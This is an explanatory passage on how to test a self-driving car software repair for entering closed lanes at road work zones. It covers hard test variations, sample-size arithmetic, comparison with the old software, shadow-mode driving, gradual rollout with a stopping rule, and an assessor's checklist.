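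Testing recognition requires real sensors and many variations. A crew could knock over a cone, widen the spacing between cones, remove the advance sign, or use a truck to hide the start of the closure. Difficult variations reveal faults in far fewer tests than ordinary closures do. If the software enters 1 in 500 ordinary closures, it has an 82% chance of handling 100 of them without a mistake. If it fails 1 in 20 of the difficult ones, 59 tests give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

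Testers should run the old software through the same tests. If it enters 10 of 50 closures and the new version enters none, that is good evidence that the repair made a difference. If the old version also avoids all 50, the tests are too easy to show whether the repair worked.

Some of the test closures should be new to the engineers who wrote the repair. Otherwise, the repair may fix the seven Bay Area scenes and little else. A separate team could choose closures from other states, run by other contractors, and include lanes closed by patrol cars. A test set limited to construction zones would have included the Burlingame closure but missed the traffic break.

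The last stage before driverless service could be supervised driving past real closures, which the public work-zone feeds would help to find. A specialist can drive while the software runs in the background and records what it would have done, so a wrong choice endangers nobody. This works well for testing the decision to enter a lane. It is less useful for testing what happens afterwards, because the specialist will not follow the software into the closure. Track tests should check whether the car detects its mistake, slows down and leaves safely.

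Even good tests can miss something, so cars should return to service gradually. Waymo could start with a few cars in one area, expose them to many different closures, and decide in advance what would make it stop the rollout. With a hazard this serious, one unexplained entry into a closed lane should be enough to stop it.

An assessor reviewing a repair could check for the following:

- **Cause:** The company can reproduce the fault and show whether it lies in recognition, priorities or both.
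- **Comparison:** The old software fails the tests that the new software passes.
- **New cases:** The tests include hazards that the repair team had not seen, and ones that fall just outside the recall's description.
- **Sample size:** The company counts separate places and occasions as well as miles and cars, and states the failure rate that its results can rule out.
- **Recovery:** The tests cover what the car does after it has made the mistake.
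- **Version:** The results come from the exact software release and every generation of vehicle that will use it.
- **Side effects:** The company has rerun its tests for other hazards that the change could affect.
- **Stopping rule:** The company has said in writing which new incidents would take the cars off the road.
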